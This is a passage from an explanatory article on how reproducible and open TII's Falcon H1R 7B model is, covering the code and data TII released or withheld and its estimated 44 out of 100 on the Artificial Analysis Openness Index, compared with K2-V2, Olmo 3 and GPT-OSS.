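The technical report gives unusually specific settings, including the learning rate for reinforcement learning (2 × 10⁻⁶) and the full text of the system prompt that TII used in that stage and in its reasoning tests. It also links to code that TII contributed to two public projects. TII added support for the Falcon-H1 models to Liger Kernel, a LinkedIn library that speeds up training by combining several GPU operations into one. It gave verl, the library it used in both training stages, a faster version of the optimiser (the routine that updates the parameters) and a more efficient way to process large batches in parts.

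These contributions are useful to anyone who trains a Falcon-H1 model, but they cover only part of the system. TII built its own reinforcement-learning framework on top of verl, with the reward checkers and the cache for surplus rollouts, but the technical report has no link to it. The report also has no link to the modified hybrid block that let TII split long examples across two GPUs, or to the software that mixed the datasets in chosen proportions.

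Some numbers are missing too, such as the size of the penalty for badly formatted answers.

### What an outside team could reproduce

An outside team could repeat almost all of TII's measurements of the finished model, because the parameters are public and Chaabane and colleagues describe the tests in detail, including the exact version of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the Alibaba model that played the customer in τ²-Bench Telecom, and the OpenAI model that graded Humanity's Last Exam. The speed tests, voting experiments and safety tests all use public software or prompts.

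The team could also attempt the training, starting from the same base model so that it wouldn't have to repeat the earlier training on 12 trillion tokens. It could apply the published settings with verl and write the missing code itself. It would need a substitute for the worked solutions, such as the OpenThoughts dataset, which has 1.2 million examples from a known teacher model.

The result would be a similar kind of model but not a reproduction of Falcon H1R. If it scored ten points lower on AIME, the team couldn't tell whether the problems, the teacher or its own code was responsible. Guha and colleagues' results showed that the teacher alone could account for such a gap. TII credits fine-tuning with most of the model's gains in reasoning, so the fine-tuning data and the teacher's identity are the most important omissions.

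Without the training data, outsiders also cannot check some of TII's claims. They cannot search the examples for reworded test questions, so they have to take the contamination results on trust. They also cannot repeat the experiments on wrong solutions, mixed teachers or the share of mathematics in the training data.

### A score of 44 for openness

Artificial Analysis gave Falcon H1R 44 out of 100 on its Openness Index, as Victoria Bazir reported for AIgazine. The index adds up points for what a developer releases and on what terms, to a maximum of 18, and converts the total to a scale of 100. A score of 44 therefore corresponds to 8 points:

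8 / 18 × 100 ≈ 44

Artificial Analysis awards up to six points for making a model available and up to 12 for disclosing how the developer made it. The table shows one way Falcon H1R could have earned its eight points under these rules, next to the points for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

| Component | Maximum | Falcon H1R 7B (estimate) | K2-V2 |
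|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the parameters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for the parameters | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Access to the training data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Licence for the training data | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Description of the method | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training code | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 8 | 16 |

In its scoring guide, Artificial Analysis gives one point for a licence that allows commercial use but requires attribution, and one for naming openly available training software without releasing the full code. Falcon H1R fits both descriptions. The split of points between data and method is less certain. Artificial Analysis might have given one point for TII's partial description of its data and only two for the method, which would also bring the total to eight.

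K2-V2 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models share the highest score on the index, 89. K2-V2 loses two points only because its data licence requires attribution. In *K2-V2*, MBZUAI calls it the only fully open model that both performs well and can be reproduced, which is debatable given Olmo 3's equal score. MBZUAI (2026) later released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model that is built on K2-V2 and also scores 89, and opened everything from the original training data to the evaluation.

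Two models closer to Falcon H1R in size also scored higher. Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, scores 89. NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index. NVIDIA had released more than a trillion tokens of its pretraining data and some of the data from later training stages. Small reasoning models, even hybrid ones, can be much more open than Falcon H1R.

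More open models don't necessarily perform better. VentureBeat lists Artificial Analysis's AIME 2025 score for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think as 73.7%, while TII measured 83.1% for Falcon H1R. Artificial Analysis also doesn't treat any score on the Openness Index as ideal, because developers may have competitive, legal or safety reasons to withhold material.

Bazir also reports that Falcon H1R scored lower than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 8B but higher than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Falcon H1R scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B because of TII's technical report, whereas OpenAI disclosed little about its model's training. That makes Falcon H1R the more open model for a researcher who wants to know how it was trained. But OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B under Apache 2.0, which has no use policy and earns full marks for the licence, so a company that wants to build a product would have more freedom with GPT-OSS-20B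 despite its lower score.
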